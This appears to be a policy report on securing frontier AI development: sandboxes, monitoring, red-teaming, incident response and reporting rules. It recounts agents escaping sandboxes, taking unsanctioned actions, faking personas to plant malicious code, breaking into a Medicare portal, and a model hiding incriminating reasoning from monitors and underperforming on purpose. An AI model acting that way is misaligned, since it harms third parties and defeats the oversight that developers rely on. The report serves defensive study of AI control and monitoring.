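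A faulty sandbox does further harm in training, because a model may be rewarded for getting its answer by going outside its permitted limits. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Anthropic tested the effect by training a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulated scenarios, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment shows that the model tends to attempt escape but doesn't show whether it could get out of a real sandbox.

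### Runs with the internet on

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models tried to break into two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

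| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These percentages are rough at best because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and files on the public internet that later agents found and used.

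In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. The virtual machines protected AISI's own systems but couldn't protect third parties on the internet. That required finer control over which sites the agents could contact and what they could do there. The instructions named the simulated networks as the target and ruled out several systems, but OpenAI notes that they didn't specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution.

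AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding network controls and live monitoring to these tests, along with checks that the tasks are solvable. Staff will have to justify internet access each time.

### Why two barriers may be no better than one

If a developer carries out 10,000 runs, each with a 0.1% chance of containing an open route to the internet, it should expect 10,000 × 0.001, or ten, leaks. If it adds a second barrier that fails 1% of the time, independently of the first, a leak requires both to fail. The probability of that in a given run is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The expected number of leaks falls to 0.1, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 – (1 – 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%.

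That hundredfold improvement disappears if one configuration file controls both barriers. A wrong line that opens the first also opens the second, so in the runs where the second barrier is needed, it fails every time instead of 1% of the time. The developer is back to ten expected leaks. Even a small overlap does a lot of damage:

| Share of open routes caused by an error that also opens the second barrier | Expected leaks in 10,000 runs | Chance of at least one |
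| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 10% |
| One in ten | 1.1 | 66% |
| Half | 5.1 | 99% |
| All | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The table is still based on the assumption that errors affect runs one at a time. In practice, staff copy the same configuration across thousands of runs, so an error may affect all of them or none. Irregular's customers were separate companies with separate models, but they used the same evaluator, so its mistake affected them all. At OpenAI, the package store connected sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated, so an agent that found a way out could tell the others.

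A developer can make barriers more independent by having different teams set them up with different software. It can then test this by opening one barrier on purpose, in a supervised trial, and checking that the other still blocks everything, since a second barrier that has never been tested alone may not work.

### What public money could add

Developers can pay for ordinary sandboxes themselves. A firewall rule costs very little, and Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026. Subsidies for ordinary sandboxes would mostly fund work that developers would do anyway.

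A realistic simulated internet is a better candidate for public funding. It takes a lot of work to build, every developer needs roughly the same one, and one developer's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Irregular says that internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, and that evaluators usually have only 48 to 72 hours to finish. If no good substitute is ready, an evaluator will probably open a real connection. A publicly funded test range could provide a closed network with ready-made companies, websites, package repositories and simulated users. Agents could then try to deceive a simulated software maintainer without bothering a real person.

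The strongest objection to a shared range is that it could repeat the Irregular failure on a larger scale, because one error would affect every developer that used it. Public ownership wouldn't prevent this, as AISI's incident shows. Models might also learn to recognise the range and behave differently there, so the operator would have to keep changing it. A government could reduce the first risk by publishing the design for developers to run on their own equipment and having a separate organisation check each installation. It would still have to budget for maintenance as well as construction.

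Common standards would cost much less and could come sooner. The most useful rule might be one that specifies who checks the connection, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that it was open. Before each evaluation, one named person at each organisation could sign a short record of the permitted connections, the test that confirmed them and the conditions for stopping.

Some of this work has begun. Irregular is preparing a white paper on evaluation practices, and OpenAI plans to bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other laboratories. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has drawn up a matrix of the risks of different kinds of outside access to closed models and ways to reduce them.

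A standard should also require evaluators to report how many incidents they have had. The Record notes that Irregular hasn't given a total, and quotes a computer scientist who found "a lot of marketing spin" in Irregular's account. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but that rate means little to outsiders unless they know how many simulations there were.

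### When software barriers aren't enough

The calculation about independent barriers treats failures as accidents. A model that is good at finding software flaws can make several barriers fail, because containers, hypervisors and firewalls are all software. If the agent can defeat the second barrier half the time instead of 1% of the time, that barrier reduces ten expected leaks to five instead of 0.1. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models can find unknown flaws and attack security controls. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

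Physical separation prevents an agent from using a software flaw to reach the internet, because no cable or radio link leads there. But a model running outside the isolated site would need a connection to its sandbox, so the accelerators and the weights have to be inside the site too. An outside test range would then hold a copy of the developer's weights, its most valuable asset, and would need the protections of a weight enclave. RAND's proposed inference centres, which would run finished models behind one-way links, might be suitable hosts.

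Isolation on this scale would slow the work down. Staff would have to bring in every software package in advance, and they would probably need to work on site and carry results out on inspected disks. This seems reasonable for a few evaluations of the strongest models with their filters off, but it would be very expensive for reinforcement learning, which may need millions of runs and a large share of a developer's chips.

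The supervised escape test gives developers one way to decide when to stop relying on software and move a test to a site with no outside connection. If a model gets out of the inner sandbox through a flaw that staff can fix, they can repair it and test again. If the model keeps finding new ways out after each repair, they have good reason to move the test.

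## Monitoring, and testing the defences by attack

A barrier that fails unnoticed, as several did in 2026, gives an intruder or an AI agent plenty of time to act, so a developer also needs records of what happens on its systems and a quick way to examine them. It then has to test whether its barriers and monitoring would work against a real attacker, usually by hiring people to attack its systems.

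### What to record

| Record | Details worth keeping | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the weights | Which person or program read which copy, and how much of it | Someone copying a whole file when the job needed only the model's answers |
| Outbound data | Volume and destination for each machine, by hour and by month | A slow leak of the weights |
| Use of credentials | The time, place and target of every login | A stolen key in use in two cities at once |
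| Changes to code and settings | The author, the approver and the previous version | A disabled alarm or a new backdoor |
| Actions of AI agents | Each command and its result, the agent's instructions and its written reasoning | An agent working outside its task |

Monitoring needs to track outbound data over both short and long periods. Suppose a thief sends out a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabytes a day. An alarm set at 50 gigabytes a day will not go off, and the thief will finish in 100 days. But the total after one month is 300 gigabytes, which should stand out on a machine that normally sends 20 a month. A physical cap on outgoing data would slow the leak further.

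An intruder will probably try to delete the evidence, so each machine should send its records immediately to a separate store that accepts new entries but no changes. The developer should keep these records for years. If a spy got in two years ago and the logs cover only the last 90 days, investigators may never learn how it happened. Few employees should have access to the store, because it contains research secrets and the models' written reasoning, which rivals want for distillation.

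Gekker and colleagues point out that separate credentials for each agent also make the records more useful. If agents share one login, investigators can see what happened but not which agent did it.

Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's measures for SL2 to SL4 with five existing standards and guides, and found no detailed standard for several of them, including monitoring interactions with the weights. A grant that required only "industry-standard monitoring" would therefore leave the developer to decide what that meant.

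### Rules, anomaly detection and AI reviewers

A rule raises an alarm when a specific condition occurs, such as an unapproved machine requesting the weights. Rules are cheap and fast, but they miss anything the people who wrote them didn't anticipate. One of the most useful kinds relies on a honeypot, a fake file or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, so almost any use of it deserves investigation.

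Anomaly detection compares activity with what is normal for the person or machine involved. It may catch a new kind of attack, such as someone using an accountant's login to explore a research cluster at night. However, researchers often do unusual things for good reasons, and an intruder who increases activity slowly enough may start to look normal.

AI reviewers can judge whether an agent's action fits its task. Deleting a folder is fine if a user asked the agent to clear out old files, but alarming if she asked for a summary of them. This judgment is hard to write as a rule, and people can't read millions of commands a day.

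OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that works in stages. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the whole sequence of actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

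This rule sensibly favours caution, but an agent could still act for an hour before anyone stops it, because OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes just to issue the alert. At one action every ten seconds, that is 360 actions.

Coverage matters as much as speed. OpenAI admits that its earlier monitoring didn't cover every training run or other use in which models had tools. Its internal coding agents were better covered. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, less than 0.1% of their traffic went unmonitored, mainly in bespoke or local setups. Even that small gap could matter, because an employee with something to hide has a reason to use those setups.

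Reviewers also need to see whole sequences of actions. An agent might read a password and use it on another machine an hour later, and neither step would look alarming alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI added monitoring of whole sequences before restoring limited access.

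People are most useful where the answer depends on something outside the record, such as whether a manager approved an odd transfer. They also have to decide whether a doubtful alarm justifies stopping an expensive training run. But Gekker and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many requests get tired and approve them without checking. They suggest showing reviewers a short summary of each request that highlights the riskiest parts, with the full details available. They also advise against relying on one AI agent to check another, because models trained on similar data are likely to miss the same problems.

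### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A reviewer who reads it may find a plan to break a rule before the model carries it out.

A model's written reasoning became less reliable as evidence in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

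A model may not need to write down its reasoning. The news site Transformer reports that, in AISI's tests, Astra solved maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, and did so without written steps.

These findings don't show that Astra hides its intentions in normal use. Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a model that was better at keeping signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning might also get fewer flags.

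Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, said that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. Developers have good reason to monitor actions separately, because an agent can leave the theft of a file out of its written reasoning but still has to read the file and send it somewhere. Public money could fund research into ways of examining a model's internal activity, which don't depend on what the model writes.

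### Ten thousand alerts a day

Suppose a developer's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are breaches, and a detector catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. On average, it raises 9.5 true alerts a day (10 × 0.95) and about 10,000 false ones (9,999,990 × 0.001). An analyst who opens an alert therefore has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of finding a breach.

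At ten minutes each, the alerts take about 1,670 hours a day, or about 210 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If each analyst works five days a week, the developer needs about 290 to cover all seven days, before allowing for holidays. Catching every breach would add only half an alert a day, so the staffing depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

| Arrangement | Alerts people see each day | Real breaches among them | Analysts needed each day | Breaches missed each day |
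| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The detector alone | 10,010 | 9.5 | 210 | 0.5 |
| A stricter setting that catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.01% of other actions | 1,008 | 8 | 21 | 2 |
| The original detector, then a second filter that passes on 95% of the real breaches and 2% of the false alarms | 209 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The second filter saves the work of about 205 analysts a day but misses one more breach every two days. It examines only the 0.1% of actions that the detector flags, so it can be slow and expensive to run.

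As with two sandbox barriers, a second filter helps less if both filters make the same mistakes. If the second filter let through half the false alarms from the first, there would be enough work for more than 100 analysts.

Automatic blocking stops a breach without waiting for an analyst. Blocking everything the detector flagged would stop 9.5 of the 10 breaches immediately, but would also stop 10,000 legitimate actions a day. For a task that takes 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one wrongful interruption would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. Blocking only what both filters flag would reduce that chance to about 2%, provided the second filter can decide before the action goes through.

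A developer can also match its response to the harm an action could do. For example, it might automatically block any unapproved attempt to read the weights, but have someone later review a strange command that was run inside a sealed sandbox.

### How a red team exercise works

A red team attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked detailed specifications for top-level red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming. They disclose the conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with it in mind.

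The specifications matter because a company can hire a small team, forbid the team's most promising attacks and then announce that it passed. Suppose a developer wants to test its defences against a crime syndicate, RAND's third class of attacker. The contract might give ten experienced professionals four months and $1 million to steal a dummy file the size of the real weights. Using a dummy file tests whether theft is possible without putting the real weights at risk.

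The team starts with an ordinary researcher's login, as if it had already bribed or tricked someone. This saves weeks and tests what would stop an attacker who is already inside. The contract also lets the team try to enter the building, plant a device and leave with a disk. Only a few executives know about the exercise, so the security staff respond as they would to a real attack. One of them can stop the exercise if it risks causing damage.

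Gekker and colleagues suggest, as an example, two weeks to repair urgent weaknesses and four for other high-priority ones. The team should also report weaknesses that it found but couldn't exploit, because a better attacker might be able to. After the repairs, the team attacks again to check them. If it gets in through a close variant of the same flaw, the developer probably needs to redesign that part of the system.

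To find out whether its spending improved security, a funder needs one attack exercise before the spending and another after it, with the same attacker budget and starting point. If the first team takes a dummy file in 12 days without being noticed, and staff catch the second team after 50 days, before it has the file, the money has probably helped. But a smaller budget or a login with less access in the second exercise could produce the same result without any improvement in security.

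### Commercial testers and intelligence agencies

Commercial red teams can imitate crime syndicates and some leading state-sponsored groups, but Gekker and colleagues say that none can fully imitate the most capable states. Commercial tests also tend to be shorter. Mitch and colleagues found that they typically last two to three months, whereas a CISA team spent eight months assessing one federal agency. Some government teams can also draw on classified knowledge of how foreign spies work.

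Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command. The attackers would exploit zero-days, physically break into facilities, deceive staff and use insider logins. Developers would have to quickly fix any critical weaknesses the exercises revealed.

Staffing is an obstacle. If five developers each had four exercises a year and each exercise took eight months, the agencies would need at least 14 teams working all year. With shorter exercises they would need fewer teams but would lose one of their main advantages over commercial testers. Mitch and colleagues report that government red teams already struggle to keep staff and that CISA's red teams lost people in early 2025.

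Developers may object as well. A government team could see their trade secrets and customers' data, disrupt their work, or find weaknesses that lead to more regulation. The team would also learn how to break into their systems, which matters if the government might later want access that a developer would refuse.

The agencies also have a reason to hold back. If the NSA uses a zero-day against a developer and explains how, the developer can fix the flaw and warn others, and the agency may lose a way into foreign systems. If it doesn't explain, the developer remains exposed to any other state that finds the same flaw. The US government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret.

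For exercises that test defences against the top class of attacker, Gekker and colleagues suggest giving the red team the access that a zero-day would have provided. This tests the remaining defences without revealing the flaw, but it doesn't help the developer fix it. A government could instead require the agencies to disclose every flaw they use within a fixed time, but they would then probably leave their best tools out of the exercises.

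Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team", in which government attackers and company defenders work openly together. Defenders can learn from each attack as it happens, and the two sides can build trust. But a purple team can't show whether staff would notice an unannounced attack.

It makes sense for the developer to pay for commercial testing first. An intelligence agency shouldn't spend eight months and use up a rare zero-day testing a company that still keeps copies of its weights on laptops.

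### What intelligence agencies can share

Mitch and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threat information. Strategic information covers which states are targeting AI developers and how seriously. Operational information describes a particular campaign and its methods. Tactical information includes details such as the internet addresses an attacker uses. One industry expert told them that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few broader assessments, which executives need to set a budget.

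Secrecy limits how much intelligence agencies can say in their most valuable warnings. If an agency knows about a planned theft because it is listening to the planners, a precise warning could reveal how it knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share for this reason, but notes that agencies can still share what they have learned from running their own secure facilities.

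An agency can also write a tearline, a version of a report that leaves out the secret source. The agency might tell developers to look for a certain address in their logs without explaining why. Developers can act on this straight away but can't judge how reliable it is. Staff with security clearances can learn more, but only in a secure room, and they often can't tell the engineers who would use the information.

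Mitch and colleagues describe a scheme in which one federal agency sends developers a tearline, the part of an intelligence report cleared for wider sharing, about a campaign of deceptive emails. The developers search their records and report back even if they find nothing, which helps the government see how far the campaign has spread. Those that found traces then receive more detail. The scheme works only if the developers' logs go back far enough.

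Companies may hesitate to take part without legal protection for the data they share. They also have limited time to read what they receive. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies sent too much information could miss the one report that would have stopped an attack, so they advise asking developers what they need before building new channels.

### Measures an auditor could use

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
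| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detection | Time from the first unauthorised action until staff recognise it | Leaving out attacks that nobody noticed |
| Catch rate | Share of planted test breaches that staff notice | Planting only easy ones |
| Coverage | Share of machines and agent activity in the monitoring system | Counting only the machines the developer knows about |
| Repairs | Share of findings fixed by the deadline that also pass a retest | Treating trivial and critical findings alike |
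| Alert backlog | Number of unread alerts and the age of the oldest | Closing alerts without reading them |

In the 2026 incidents, detection took three days at AISI, nine days for OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack and about three months for Anthropic's earliest case.

An average detection time can hide the worst failures. Suppose staff notice 12 of 20 planted breaches, six of them within ten minutes. A median of ten minutes leaves out the eight breaches they missed. If the auditor counts those eight as slower than all the others, the median for all 20 falls among the three slowest detections, which may have taken hours.

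Planted breaches are also the best way to estimate what share of breaches staff catch, because nobody can count the real ones that went unnoticed. If staff catch 95 out of 100 planted breaches, the true rate for breaches of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. The rate may be much lower for cleverer attacks.

A year of quarterly red team exercises without a break-in is encouraging but doesn't show that the weights are safe. A team with a 50% chance of success each time would still fail all four times about 6% of the time. Smaller automated tests can run between exercises, and OpenAI is investing in using its own models to test its defences continuously.

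Once funding depends on a security score, companies have a reason to improve the score instead of their security. Gekker and colleagues call for research into whether different assessors reach the same conclusions, and whether companies with good scores have fewer incidents. They also point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. An inspector who worked at an AI developer every day could see whether staff read monitoring alerts when no audit was due.

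## Responding to a theft or an escape

Once staff confirm that an alert is real, they have to act before they understand everything that happened. A developer can save time by writing down the steps in advance and naming who decides each one. After a theft, the thief has a copy that the developer can't take back. After an escape, the developer usually has a detailed record of what its agent did, but the victim may not know that anything happened.

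### If someone may have stolen the weights

The order matters because a step taken too early can destroy evidence or help the thief.

1. Close the outbound routes. The security lead on duty should be able to do this alone, at any hour. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to leave, which may be less time than it takes to wake an executive. Staff should disconnect the machines but leave them switched on, because the intruder's programs and keys may exist only in memory.
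2. Preserve the logs. The lead investigator copies them to a separate store and stops any automatic deletion. The company's lawyers decide who may handle the copies, so that a court can rely on them later.
3. Estimate how much left. Investigators compare the outbound data with the normal volume, and the chief security officer decides whether to treat the model as stolen.
4. Replace credentials. The chief security officer chooses the moment, because an intruder who still has a hidden way in can steal the new passwords too. Signing keys and administrators' accounts come first.
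5. Tell the authorities. The general counsel does this by a deadline that the board has set beforehand, so that nobody can put it off while hoping for better news. In the United States, the FBI can investigate and CISA can warn other companies.
6. Prepare defenders for misuse of the copy. The chief executive decides what to reveal about the model's abilities, and the government decides which other organisations need a warning.

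While model weights may still be leaving, the developer should normally close the routes out first, even though this alerts the intruder and makes the investigation less complete. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a few days to find every way in, which can make sense for an ordinary break-in.

The estimate in the third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a machine that normally sends 20 gigabytes a month has sent 320. The extra 300 gigabytes is less than a third of a one-terabyte model, but a thief could have compressed the model to a quarter of its size, or 250 gigabytes, so the developer should assume the thief has a working copy. If the model was encrypted and investigators can show the key never left the developer's systems, the developer has much less to worry about.

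Before it finishes a model, a developer can do most of the work for the last step of the response. It can keep a short file on what the model could do without its safeguards and who would need to know if it were stolen. If the stolen model were unusually good at finding software flaws, the developer could give the makers of widely used software access to its own copy, so that they could fix flaws before the thief exploited them. Cloud companies could also look for the stolen model on the chips they rent out, although a state with its own data centres wouldn't need to rent any. The drawback of a public warning is that other criminals learn that a copy exists and may be for sale.

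### If an agent acts outside its bounds

| Step | What staff do | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the agent and related runs | Cut the link between model and sandbox, cancel the agent's credentials, and pause every run that shares its settings or services | The engineer on call, without asking anyone |
| Preserve evidence | Save the sandbox, instructions, commands and written reasoning before routine cleaning deletes them | The lead investigator |
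| Find what it left behind | List the accounts, programs, messages and copied passwords, inside and outside the company | The lead investigator, but only the owner can allow a search of an outside system |
| Warn victims | Send the known facts within a day or two, then updates | A named incident manager, working to a fixed deadline |
| Resume work | Check a written list of conditions | A senior executive who isn't responsible for the training schedule |

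Pausing 1,000 runs because of one agent is expensive, so engineers will hesitate to do it unless the company has promised not to blame them for a false alarm.

Cleaning up other organisations' systems can also get a developer into legal trouble. If its agent has left a program on a hospital's server, the developer may have the password needed to delete the program. But logging in would be another unauthorised entry, and deleting the program might erase evidence. The developer should instead tell the hospital where the program is and let the hospital's staff remove it.

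After a repair, work should resume only once staff have tried the old route and failed, searched earlier runs for the same behaviour, confirmed that the victims have received the warning, and checked that another attempt would set off an alarm. A repair alone should not be enough, because OpenAI's repair in July 2026 held for only a day.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal to let the US Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. The companies would also have to build the means to do so. An official would almost always be slower than the engineer on call, so this power would mainly be useful against a company that refused to stop.

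### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

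The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The government rated the incident's impact as low, but the same delays could have been dangerous if the flaw had been in a hospital's system.

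In eastern Australian time, the break-in happened early on 19 June and OpenAI's email notice arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days later. Most accounts date the break-in to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, which makes 84 days, but those dates mix two time zones.

| Interval, in Australian time | Length | What would have shortened it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the break-in on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | A live alarm on agents' use of the internet |
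| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days | A deadline for sending partial facts |
| From the email to the first time the agency's staff read it | 35.5 hours | A contact on duty day and night |
| From the first reading to the portal's shutdown on 15 September | Just over four days | Authority to shut down a minor system before confirming the flaw |
| From the email to notice reaching the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Nine days | An agreed list of people to tell |

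The longest delay came before OpenAI discovered the break-in, because nobody was looking for one. The company found it only when it reviewed billions of old runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then spent about another month gathering facts before emailing the agency, Services Australia, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day, and a weekend passed before its staff began to test the claim.

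Australia's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI on 6 October but doesn't seem to have published any findings yet. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone, but had since learned to send even partial information. He agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

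According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. At that speed, Services Australia would have heard by 21 June. One case described by the company is weak evidence of a lasting change, but it suggests that most of the 83 days were avoidable.

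Looking for old incidents costs much more than catching new ones. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

The Australian government has set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and is considering a law that would make companies report them. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome such a law.

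### Who must report, and how fast

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
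| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The California deadlines come from the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, presents New York's 72-hour limit as a marked departure from California's law. New York's law also lets a developer correct its report later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This makes it easier to report before all the facts are known.

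The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If a spy stole a developer's weights, the developer could therefore have no duty to tell California if nobody had been hurt yet.

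The Medicare break-in probably wouldn't have qualified either. If it had, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, California's deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before the email. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before discovery. The report would have gone to a California state office, which has no duty to tell a foreign victim.

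The EU rules are better suited to theft. The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but doesn't specify a number of days. The code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but has more room to argue about what counts as delay.

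The penalties for failing to report are small for large AI developers. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first failure and up to $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A developer that feared losing a large customer might risk the fine rather than report.

A broader federal duty to report is close but not yet in force. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) says a rule under a 2022 law would give critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA. The White House was still reviewing the rule in November. It would cover information technology companies above a certain size, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The rule seems most useful for thefts, because it is mainly for organisations reporting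 attacks on themselves. When an agent breaks into someone else's system, the duty to report might fall on a victim that hasn't noticed the attack.

Congress is divided on whether to go further. At a hearing on 2 December, a witness from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). A Republican member replied that Congress should first identify where existing laws are inadequate, since a rule that takes two or three years to write may be out of date by the time it is finished. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of the law, but a duty to notify victims promptly should stay relevant as the technology changes.

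### The information-sharing law of 2015

A company that has just found an intruder may want to warn its rivals, but its lawyers may object. Customers could use the warning in a lawsuit, regulators could use it as evidence, and talks between competitors could look like collusion. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that voluntarily share signs of an attack or ways to stop one. It also exempts what they share with the government from disclosure under public-records laws.

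For example, a developer might find that thieves got in through a flaw in a supplier's software. Under the Act, it could share the thieves' methods and internet addresses with CISA and other developers with less legal risk. The Act helps less when an agent escapes and breaks into someone else's systems. It protects the developer for sharing information but doesn't excuse the break-in, so a developer that warns a victim is still admitting that its agent was the attacker.

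The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress later revived it for short periods. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk, but a Senate vote in July to open debate on its own version failed by 50 votes to 46. In early December, congressional leaders were reportedly considering combining the defence bill with a government funding bill (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). Congress doesn't seem to have renewed the Act beyond 11 December.

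Renewing the Act would cost taxpayers very little. Repeated short extensions weaken it even while it is in force, because a company has little reason to build a permanent system for sharing data if its legal protection may end in a few weeks.

### Responders, a reporting point and exercises

In November 2025, before the year's incidents, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* set out a plan for US government incident response. Egan, Michaels and Withers wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

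One proposal is for AI companies to help update CISA's response playbooks, the step-by-step guides that federal agencies follow. The playbooks would define an "AI incident" and distinguish between attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that endanger critical services. These categories would help officials decide whom to call. Services Australia treated OpenAI's email as a report of an ordinary software flaw, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only after a minister's adviser asked.

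A standing response team could be fairly cheap. Staffing five posts day and night takes 21 people working 40 hours a week, or about 25 with cover for leave. Egan and colleagues estimate that 100 staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would cost $34.2 million, or $342,000 each. At that rate, 25 people would cost about $8.6 million a year, which is what OpenAI's review of old records cost every 17 days.

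Leading developers should pay for their own responders. A public team would be more useful to victims, such as a small charity or a local hospital that has just learned that an AI agent has been in its systems. Serious AI incidents may be too rare to keep 25 specialists busy, but the government could reduce the waste by adding them to an existing cyber response team and having them run exercises between incidents.

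A single reporting point would probably be the best value for money. It needs one address and telephone number, someone on duty, and a list of contacts in other agencies and countries. The officer on duty would forward each report to everyone with a legal right to it, so that a developer wouldn't have to work out who to tell during a crisis. CISA could extend its existing reporting portal to do this. A central store of reports would be an attractive target for spies, so it should hold only what responders need.

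Joint exercises would show whether these arrangements work. CISA's partnership with industry held two on AI in 2024, the first of which included OpenAI and Microsoft, and used the results in a guide to sharing information. Egan and colleagues want such exercises held regularly. In a very simple exercise, an organiser could send a fictitious notice to an agency's public inbox on a Friday afternoon, then measure how long it takes for someone to shut down the affected system and tell the minister.

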